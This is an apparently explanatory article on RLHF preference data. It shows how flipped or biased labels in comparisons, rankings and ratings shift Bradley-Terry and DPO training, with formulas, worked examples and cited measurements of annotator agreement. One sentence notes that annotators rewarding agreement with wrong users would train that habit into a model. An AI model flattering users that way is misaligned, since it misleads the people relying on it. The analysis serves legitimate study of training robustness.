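# How preference data formats amplify or dampen individual labeling errors

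## Preference formats, labeling errors and how to measure an error's effect

Preference data record which outputs of an AI system someone judged to be better. Developers of language models collect these data for the later stages of training, once a model can write fluently and follow instructions. They are most useful for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or which of two poems is better. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the judge is now often another AI model. Some of these judgments are wrong. A choice between two responses, a ranking of eight and a score out of ten enter training through different formulas, so the same lapse of attention can affect training far more in one format than in another.

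### From a judgment to a trained model

In preference training, a language model generates two or more responses to a prompt, and a human or AI annotator judges them. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, writes that the reason to have people judge responses instead of writing them is that they can reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't yet write the better one themselves.

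Developers can then use the preference data in two ways. The older method starts by training a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Training adjusts the network so that its scores fit the annotators' judgments as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the newer method, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains the language model on the preference data without a separate reward model.

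The judgment itself can come in five formats.

- In a pairwise comparison, the annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Lambert gives the example of a bare "Paris." against a longer answer that adds some history and the Eiffel Tower, where the annotator picks the longer one.
- In a ranking, the annotator puts three or more responses in order. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, on responses that people had ranked.
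- In a best-of-N choice, the annotator names only the best of N responses, as when a user of an image generator picks one picture out of four. (Best-of-N sampling is something else: generating N responses at use time and keeping the one a reward model scores highest.)
- In a rating, the annotator gives one response a score on a fixed scale, say 4 out of 5 for a correct but plain answer about Paris.
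- In a graded comparison, the annotator also says how much better the preferred response is. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used a scale from -3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a rating has no built-in reference point, so the annotator has to stay consistent from one response to the next without help. A comparison provides a reference point but conveys little information per label. A ranking conveys more information but takes more work.

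Much of this variety disappears before training because, according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the data to pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes converting a ranking by taking two responses at a time and labeling each pair by rank. One ranking then becomes several training examples, and a mistake in it can affect more than one of them.

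### The formulas behind comparisons and rankings

To learn scores from comparisons, developers need a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and got its name from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ for "the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$". Then

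$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each wins half the time. A margin of 1 between their scores gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a margin of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the margin matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probabilities.

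A reward model then learns by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it, $y_w$ the response on record as the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The loss is low when the scores gave the recorded choices a high probability. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the record is correct. If somebody clicked the wrong button, the worse response simply is $y_w$.

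Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the score. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, produces $y$ in answer to $x$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the same probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training, and let $\beta > 0$ be a constant that controls how strongly training holds the model close to that reference. DPO gives each response the score

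$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

which is positive when the model in training is likelier to produce the response than the reference model is. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\hat r$ in place of $r$. (The derivation also leaves a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of the margin.) A wrong comparison therefore acts on the scores by the same formula in both methods. The methods differ in how the scores depend on the network.

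For rankings the counterpart is the Plackett-Luce model. If the annotator ranks $K$ responses with $y_1$ first and $y_K$ last,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The product's factors, from left to right, describe an annotator who picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of the rest, and so on until one is left. When $K = 2$, the annotator makes only one pick and the product is the single factor $e^{r(x,y_1)}/(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)})$, which is Bradley-Terry. For any $K$, the first factor alone gives the probability of a best-of-N choice. The model relies on Luce's choice axiom, a strong assumption that the relative chance of picking one response over another stays the same whatever else is on the list. Fang and colleagues note that critics find a closely related assumption too restrictive,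 and that people keep using it largely because the mathematics is manageable.

Training on ratings does not require a model of how annotators choose between responses, because it can fit the score directly to the annotator's number. Training on graded comparisons usually uses a modified Bradley-Terry loss.

### Kinds of error

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators sometimes choose the lower-scored response even when they make no mistake. With a margin of 1, this happens 27% of the time, and these choices make it possible to estimate the margin as 1 rather than 5. Problems come from mistakes beyond this expected variation. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates the two separately. It first samples each label with a probability that depends on the score difference, then reverses it with a fixed probability that does not depend on the scores.

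That second step produces random flips, which are comparisons recorded the wrong way round for reasons unrelated to the responses, such as a misclick. Experimenters like random flips because they are easy to inject at a known rate, but real flips are probably less evenly spread across comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lists distraction and deliberate tampering among the causes, but models the chance of a flip as depending on the content and on how the two responses relate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more noise than simple ones.

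A near-tie error swaps two responses of similar quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this kind of noise by dividing the difference between two items by a "temperature" before applying the logistic function. Raising the temperature flips many close cases and leaves the clear ones mostly unchanged. The labels in that experiment recorded which of two preferences was stronger, but the same method can be applied to responses. It seems to model a tired but honest annotator better than flipping every label with equal probability does.

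A top-rank error puts a worse response first, whatever the difference in quality. It can also be a near-tie error, as when the two best responses are nearly equal and the labeler swaps them. It needs its own name because a best-of-N choice records only the top position.

Annotators can make errors even when they rate a single response instead of comparing two. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers, for people who had scored identical content more than once. One annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt, a slip probably caused by not reading it. Another gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is harder to call a slip, because it is not clear that anyone has an opinion about such a greeting that a score could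 misrepresent.

Labeling errors can also come from systematic misjudgment, where the errors lean the same way. For example, an AI judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four AI judges agreed with the reference answers on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the order left the verdict unchanged, but on 47–51% of the pairs where the swap reversed it, which is about chance. Asking again does not help much with this bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) warns that a preference for the first position can skew the majority verdict even after averaging over repeated trials.

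Human annotators have leanings too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), all three AI graders rated the preferred responses as more agreeable, on average, than the rejected ones in all three datasets. Agreeing with the user is often correct, so this doesn't prove the labels are wrong. But to the extent that annotators reward agreement when the user is wrong, collecting more labels from them will reinforce that habit in the model.

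### Error, disagreement and how often annotators agree

Annotators can disagree without either of them making a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, after setting aside cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these cases to find out why. Length was the most common reason (38% and 44%; a case could have several), and ambiguous prompts played a part in about 20%. Mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may catch and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from taste rather than annotator error. The researchers who sorted the cases agreed with one another only moderately, but the main finding would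 hold even if many cases were reclassified.

Ghafouri and colleagues add a third possibility, that the annotator had no preference to report. They classified 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 showed no basis for any stable preference and 14 showed a preference made up on the spot. Only four looked like failures of measurement, such as careless reading. A slip, a difference in taste and the lack of a preference can all produce the same label, and the standard loss is the same for all three. Calling a label "wrong" has a definite meaning only when there is a correct answer, either the verdict the same annotator would give on a careful reading or a set of true scores that an experimenter knows in advance.

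This makes repeat judgments by the same person more informative than agreement between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged 75 of their own comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

A simple calculation converts this into a flip rate. Suppose each person has a settled preference and records it wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$, independently in each session. The two sessions then agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, so 68% agreement implies $\varepsilon \approx 20\%$. The same calculation gives about 15% for "much better" judgments and about 29% for "slightly better" ones. These estimates are rough because the sample is tiny, a second answer of "about the same" would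 count as a disagreement, and some people may really have changed their minds.

Agreement between different people varies a lot with the task and with the way of counting. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites earlier figures of 81% for MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn test questions, and 66% for Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on anonymous answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that 50 online participants matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. (Wu also found that people seldom notice when an experimenter swaps their choice.)

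Ties complicate the count of disagreements. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two humans gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time, so in most of their disagreements one of them had called a tie. AI judges are more consistent, but they still differ from one another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a judge agreed with itself on 86% of repeated trials and with a different judge on 76%.

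Published datasets often look much cleaner than this, partly because their makers removed the disagreement. The usual statistic is a weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues, who kept every annotation, report 0.268 and 0.389 for their two datasets. *HelpSteer2* (2024) started from 0.465 for helpfulness ratings and reached 0.706 after dropping untrusted annotators and keeping only the three annotations per sample that agreed best. Wang and colleagues report 0.890, which reflects both better annotators and filtering. They also kept the three closest annotations, then discarded any sample where those three were more than two points apart.

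Pan and colleagues tried to estimate the noise without collecting repeat labels. They ran an automatic error-finding tool on five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% of the labels (in PKU-SafeRLHF) and 47.8% (in SHP, a set of preferences drawn from online forums), with HH-RLHF at 39.0%. The flagged labels are only suspected errors. Tools of this kind look for labels that disagree with a model's predictions, so they will flag many labels in a dataset with many close calls, even if its annotators were careful. If 47.8% of the labels really were flipped, the data would also contain almost no signal.

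A flip rate of 15% to 30% seems a plausible guess for unfiltered human comparisons, with obvious cases near the lower end. Averages over many such labels can still be stable, provided the errors do not all lean one way. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, split its human labels into random halves and found nearly the same overall preferences in both, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975.

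### Error influence and the running example

Training works by gradient descent. At each step, the gradient tells how fast the loss would rise if each score rose a little, and the update moves the scores the opposite way. A wrong annotation contributes a wrong gradient. Its error influence is the difference between that gradient and the one the correct annotation would have produced, at the same current scores:

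$$\Delta = \nabla_{s}\,\ell(\text{wrong annotation};\, s) \;-\; \nabla_{s}\,\ell(\text{correct annotation};\, s).$$

Here $s$ is the list of current scores, $\ell$ is the loss for a single annotation, and $\nabla_s$ collects the derivatives with respect to each score. The result has one entry per response. A positive entry means that the error pushes that response's score down relative to the correct label, and a negative entry means that it pushes the score up. Under Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce the entries add up to zero, because those losses depend only on margins. Subtracting the correct gradient is important because an error both adds a push that training should not have had and removes one that it should have had.

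Error influence is a first-order measure at fixed scores, and it does not by itself predict the final model. If each score could be adjusted independently, a step with learning rate $\eta$ would change the scores by exactly $-\eta\Delta$. In a real network all scores share the same parameters, so the step also affects other responses and other prompts. The influence also changes during training. In DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues show, the gradient gives a pair more weight the more strongly the current scores contradict its label. Correct annotations elsewhere in the data also counteract the error. Influences computed from different losses are not directly comparable, because doubling a loss doubles every influence computed from it, and there is no natural way to convert between a squared error on a rating and the logarithm of a probability. Experiments are needed to determine how much harm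 remains at the end of training.

The running example has four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, with current scores 3, 2, 1 and 0. These are also their true scores. The model is already right, in other words, so whatever a wrong annotation does to it is damage. The correct annotation in each format looks like this:

| Format | Correct annotation | Its probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
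| Pairwise comparison, A and B | A is better | 73.1% |
| Pairwise comparison, A and D | A is better | 95.3% |
| Ranking | A, B, C, D | 31.3% |
| Best-of-4 choice | A | 64.4% |
| Rating | a number that matches the response's true score | none needed |
| Graded comparison, A and D | A is much better | depends on the loss |

In the ranking row, an annotator who follows the Plackett-Luce model exactly, with no misclicks or bias, puts these four responses in fully correct order less than one time in three.

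## What one flipped comparison does to a Bradley-Terry fit

Suppose an annotator prefers A to B but clicks on B by accident. The damage to the fit depends on the margin between A and B, what other comparisons the dataset contains, and how the network computes its scores.

### The gradient of a right and a wrong label

Write $m = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ for the margin. The correct label adds $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss and the flipped label adds $-\log\sigma(-m)$. Their derivatives are

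$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial m}\big[-\log\sigma(-m)\big] = \sigma(m).$$

A training step on the correct label therefore raises A's score and lowers B's, each with strength $\sigma(-m)$. A step on the flipped label moves both scores the other way with strength $\sigma(m)$. The strength is the probability that the current scores give to the outcome opposite the label, so the more a label contradicts the scores, the more it changes them.

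The ratio of the two strengths is $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = e^m$. In the running example it looks like this:

| Pair | Margin | Pull of the correct label | Pull of the flipped label | Ratio | Error influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 1 |
| A and D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 | 1 |

At a margin of 3, it takes about twenty correct labels to cancel one flipped label. But a flip has the same error influence on an obvious pair as on a close one, because error influence also counts the correct push that training lost. The wrong push and the lost one add up to $\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$ for A's score and $-1$ for B's, whatever the margin. On the pair A and D, nearly all of the influence is the wrong push. On a tied pair, each accounts for half.

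Flips that change the gradient equally can still change the fitted scores by different amounts. Suppose annotators compare A only with B, 100 times, and A wins 73 times. The fitted margin is $\log(73/27) = 0.99$. Flip one of A's wins and it falls to 0.94. If A instead beats D 95 times out of 100, flipping one win moves the margin from 2.94 to 2.75, almost four times as far. The loss curves less at large margins (its second derivative is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.197 at a margin of 1 and 0.045 at 3), so the same change in gradient moves the minimum further. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, reach a related conclusion from their error bounds, which grow without bound as win probabilities approach 0 or 1. They suggest comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, but annotators are also more likely to get close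 pairs wrong, as the same paper assumes.

### Random flips shrink large margins most

Upsets that occur without misclicks, such as B's wins over A in 27% of comparisons, do no harm on average. A's wins make up 73% of comparisons and each pulls with strength 0.27, which cancels the opposite pull of strength 0.73 from each of B's wins. Such upsets are common. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the scores of two responses come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an annotator who never misclicks orders only about 67.5% of pairs correctly.

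Random flips upset the balance. Let $p$ be the probability that the better response wins without flips. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the win rate on record becomes

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this mixture for language models, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version that gives each annotator a separate flip rate. The idea is about as old as training neural reward models on human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which amounts to a 5% flip rate because half of all random answers are right. They did this because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward is, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry model has the chance of a wrong answer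 fall towards zero as the difference grows. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they do not say where the 10% came from, and fits the number to data instead.

A random flip sometimes reverses a comparison that the worse response won, so the better one wins. The flip does harm with probability $p$ and helps with probability $1-p$, so its average influence is $2p-1$. This is 0.91 for A and D, 0.46 for A and B, and zero for an exact tie.

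The margin that the recorded win rate implies is $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$:

| True margin | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The order is the same in every column. Since $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$, the better response still wins more than half of the recorded comparisons as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. The last row gives the upper limit on a directly measured margin, $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$. At a 10% flip rate, no response can win more than 90% of its recorded comparisons, so this limit is 2.20.

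Flips shrink large margins by a larger share than small ones, so the recorded margins no longer add up as Bradley-Terry requires. If A leads B by 1 and B leads D by 2, then A should lead D by 3. After 10% flips, the first two margins are recorded as 0.78 and 1.42, which add up to about 2.19, but the direct comparison of A with D gives 1.83. No set of four scores can reproduce all the win rates, and more data of the same kind won't help.

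The fitted scores then depend on which pairs the annotators compare. If they compare only A with D, the fitted gap between A and D is 1.83. If they compare only neighbors (A with B, B with C, C with D), it is 2.33. If they compare all six pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 2.07, 1.39, 0.68 and 0. With enough clean labels, all three designs would give a gap of 3. The six-pair fit is fairly benign because it roughly multiplies every true score by 0.69.

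Errors concentrated in near-ties affect the fit differently. If they follow a temperature $T$ above 1, the better response wins with probability $\sigma(m/T)$, where $m$ is its margin over the other response. Every margin shrinks by a factor of $T$, so the margins remain additive and Bradley-Terry still fits exactly. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyzes both a constant flip rate and a flip probability that falls with distance from the decision boundary, and real labels probably contain both kinds of error.

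Whether shrinkage matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, which is enough for best-of-N sampling. The size of the margins also matters in reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal model in that setting has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so halving every margin has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A developer can correct for uniform shrinkage by lowering $\beta$, but uneven shrinkage has no such simple remedy.

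Flips can't be reliably identified from single labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that this is true even for someone who knows the true scores. If a label is as likely to be a flip as not, the best possible guess is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$, where $m$ is the difference in true scores. That is 27% for A and B and 5% for A and D. At the more realistic flip rate of 10%, a record of D beating A has a 69% chance of being a flip, but a record of B beating A has only a 23% chance, so deleting the surprising labels on close pairs would mostly remove labels that were recorded correctly.

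### How the error reaches other responses

A flip between A and B also changes how A compares with C and D. Suppose annotators compare each of the six pairs $n$ times and every response has its own free score. To first order, one flip of an A-over-B label changes the fitted margins as follows:

| Margin | Change after one flipped A–B label |
|---|---|
| A over B | −3.4/n |
| A over C | −2.2/n |
| A over D | −2.3/n |
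| B over C | +1.1/n |
| B over D | +1.1/n |
| C over D | −0.1/n |

With ten comparisons per pair, A's lead over D drops by about 0.23, though nobody mislabeled a comparison of A with D. The A–B margin shrinks by less than the 5.1/n it would lose in isolation, because annotators also compared both A and B with C and D, and those correct comparisons keep A's score up and B's down. The fit therefore spreads the error across items, which simple counting methods do not do. The Borda count, one of the rules Fang and colleagues describe, in effect ranks items by their wins and ignores indirect comparisons, so a flip changes only the two counts involved.

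This picture suits leaderboards better than reward models. Sun and colleagues contrast Chatbot Arena, which had collected over 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models (more than 26,000 per model on average), with reward modeling, where annotators typically compare each response once. $N$ responses then come with only $N/2$ comparisons, and no other comparisons constrain a response's score. If each response had its own free score, a single comparison would push the margin towards infinity in the label's direction.

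What prevents this is that one network computes all the scores. In the simplest case the score is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response and $\theta$ the weights that training adjusts. A flip of the label on A and B then changes the gradient by $\phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)$. After a step with learning rate $\eta$, the margin between two other responses $u$ and $v$, possibly to a different prompt, differs from what it would have been by

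$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)\big)^\top\big(\phi(x',u) - \phi(x',v)\big).$$

The error affects every pair that differs in the same way as A and B. If A is better because it is accurate, but B is longer, the flip makes the network reward accuracy slightly less and length slightly more. Scores for pairs that differ in unrelated ways hardly change. Flips on random pairs partly cancel because they shift the network in different directions, while errors with a common cause, such as annotators who favor long answers, add up.

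A network with many layers has no fixed features, so this calculation holds only for a small step from the current parameters. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each preference label affects a trained reward model's loss on a small validation set. With a validation set of pairs where the concise answer is the better one, for example, the method can detect labels that reward length. Whether a label counts as harmful therefore depends on the validation set.

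### Sensitivity near certainty

Indirect comparisons can also magnify a small change. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study what happens to the predicted preference between two options $i$ and $j$ when the data only compare each of them with a third option, $k$. Because margins add, the Bradley-Terry model implies

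$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1-p_{ik})(1-p_{kj})}{p_{ik}\,p_{kj}}},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$. In their example, $i$ beats $k$ 99% of the time and $k$ beats $j$ 2% of the time. Two models trained on these data miss the 99% by about one percent in opposite directions, so that one learns 0.9999 and the other 0.9801. Xu and Kankanhalli report that the first predicts $i$ over $j$ with probability of about 0.96 and the second with 0.50. (Their formula in fact gives 0.995 for the first, which makes the contrast a little stronger.)

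The jump occurs because a tiny change in a probability near certainty corresponds to a large change in margin, and the prediction for $i$ and $j$ depends on that margin. A probability of 0.9801 corresponds to a margin of 3.9, 0.99 to 4.6, and 0.9999 to 9.2. In general, $p_{ij}$ changes with $p_{ik}$ at a rate of $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})/\big(p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\big)$, which is about 22 when $p_{ik}=0.99$ and $p_{kj}=0.02$.

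Flips can cause this kind of change. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.02, and 1% of labels are flips. The recorded win rates become 0.9899 and 0.0296, and the prediction for $i$ over $j$ falls from 99.5% to 75%. A dataset with many one-sided preferences is therefore vulnerable to flip rates that would have little effect on other datasets. Higher flip rates make the indirect predictions worse but less sensitive to small changes in the recorded win rates. At 10% flips, all recorded win rates lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and a model that matches them can't have a rate of change above 2.8.

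Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, with DPO on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, the share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 1, and no comparison paired the first with the third. The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some swings fell outside the regions where the formula predicts them, which they tentatively attribute to biases in the language model and difficulties in optimization. The experiment confirms that abrupt changes happen, but it's weaker evidence that the formula explains them.

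Their theorem about rankings is the part most relevant to a choice of format. They call a prediction $M$-sensitive when it changes more than $M$ times as fast as one of the probabilities it depends on, and they measure the area of the region where this happens. For Bradley-Terry the area is

$$\frac12\ln\frac{M-1}{M+1} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt M}\ln\frac{\sqrt M+1}{\sqrt M-1},$$

or about 7.4% of all combinations of $p_{ik}$ and $p_{kj}$ for $M=2$ and 0.3% for $M=10$. For a Plackett-Luce model of $K>2$ responses it is $\beta_K^2/(6\alpha_K M^2)$, where $\alpha_K > 1$ and $\beta_K < 1$ depend on the score differences. This is always smaller than the Bradley-Terry area. It also shrinks as the ranking gets longer, because more responses raise $\alpha_K$ and lower $\beta_K$. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust, at a higher cost of data collection.

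This doesn't show that rankings withstand labeling errors better. The theorem is about changes in the probabilities a model assigns, not about annotators' error rates, so it doesn't account for a person having more chances to make a mistake when ranking eight responses than when comparing two. The Bradley-Terry area also concerns the probability that one response beats another, while the Plackett-Luce area concerns the probability of one complete ranking as a function of the probabilities of other rankings. With four responses, 24 rankings share a total probability of 1. Finally, a Plackett-Luce model implies the same pairwise probabilities as a Bradley-Terry model with the same scores, so after training on rankings, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ still follows the same formula and is just as sensitive near certainty.

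### The same gradient in DPO

In DPO the margin is the difference between the two values of $\hat r$. For a pair in which $y_1$ is truly better than $y_2$, let $m = \hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)$. The correct label contributes the gradient

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g(y_1) - g(y_2)\big],$$

where $g(y)$ is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to the parameters $\theta$. A training step therefore makes $y_1$ more likely relative to $y_2$. The flipped label reverses the sign and replaces $\sigma(-m)$ with $\sigma(m)$. The ratio is $e^m$ again. Subtract the correct gradient from the wrong one and the weights add up to 1, which leaves $\beta$ times the bracket.

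Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training if the policy is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is a linear function of fixed features, up to a normalizing term. For these policies, the bracket is the difference between the features of the two responses, which doesn't change during training. In an actual language model, the bracket depends on the current parameters, so the shift does too.

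Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without the weight $\sigma(-m)$ could make the language model degenerate. But *ROPO* (2024) warns that the same weighting may amplify wrong labels. It does increase their share of the total pull, though the pull of each wrong label less than doubles. DPO training usually starts from the reference model, where all margins are zero and every label pulls with strength 0.50. If 10% of the labels are flips, they supply 10% of the total pull. Suppose the other labels are all correct and the margin in favor of the better response grows equally on all pairs. At a margin of 1 the flips supply 23% of the pull, and at a margin of 3 they supply 69%. By then the pull of a single flip has risen from 0.50 to 0.95, while the pull of a single correct label has fallen from 0.50 to 0.05 because the model already fits it.

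The opposing effects of the correct and flipped labels balance at a margin of 2.20, which is also the ceiling for the recorded win rates when 10% of labels are flipped. Increasing all the margins together beyond that point raises the loss. Training can reduce the loss further only if the network learns to treat the flipped pairs differently from the rest.

### Repeated passes and memorized flips

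A large network can fit a flipped label by memorizing peculiarities of that pair, such as an odd phrase or an unusual prompt. One pass over the data (an epoch) gives it little opportunity to do so, since it trains on each label only once. Every further pass repeats the same wrong labels, which keep producing large updates until the model predicts them.

A toy calculation shows how quickly a flipped label can reverse a preference. Suppose the scores of A and D are free parameters, A leads by 3, and each pass moves each score by half its gradient. If the label is correct, four passes raise the margin from 3 to 3.18. If the label is flipped, the margin falls to 2.05, 1.16, 0.40 and then −0.20, so the model now scores D above A. In a real network, training on correctly labeled similar pairs counteracts the change. This effect is weaker in a small dataset, which has fewer similar pairs.

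Several teams have seen reward models overfit quickly. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that a single epoch caused overfitting when the team split rankings into pairs and shuffled them, because each response then appeared in several separate examples. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a reward model trained on HH-RLHF improved on both training and validation data during the first epoch. After that, training performance kept improving while test performance stalled and then fell slightly. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports limiting reward model training to one epoch to avoid overfitting.

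None of these cases proves that flips were to blame, since a network can also memorize irrelevant details of correctly labeled pairs. Networks can also memorize noise that doesn't come from misclicks. In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), a Bradley-Terry model generated the labels instead of people, and reward models trained with the standard loss still began to overfit after one or two epochs. When each pair is labeled only once, a network can memorize a correctly recorded win by the weaker response as easily as a flip.

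The one-epoch rule is not universal either. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained reward models for five epochs to study how they learn, and their accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall significantly. Dataset size and variety, learning rate and regularization probably all matter. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had only hundreds or thousands of comparisons per task, so they controlled overfitting by holding out part of the data and adjusting the regularization to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A wider gap suggests that the network is memorizing labels that it cannot predict from general patterns, including flipped ones.

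## How many flipped comparisons reward models and DPO tolerate

In theory, random flips shrink the margins between responses but don't change their order, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped and there is plenty of data. Researchers test this by flipping a chosen share of the labels in a preference dataset and training on the result. The original labels usually contain errors already, so a dataset with "0% flips" is rarely clean.

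### Reward model accuracy under random flips

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the recorded winner the higher score. They report that flipping labels made little difference until 30–40% of them were flipped. At 30%, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and the dataset.

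These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gets half the comparisons right. A model that keeps 90% of a clean accuracy of 70% ends up at 63%, losing 7 of its 20 points above chance. Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF did worst, keeping 78.9%, which would reduce a clean accuracy of 70% to about 55%. The chat version of Llama2-7B kept 92.7% on the same data, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, which may have helped.

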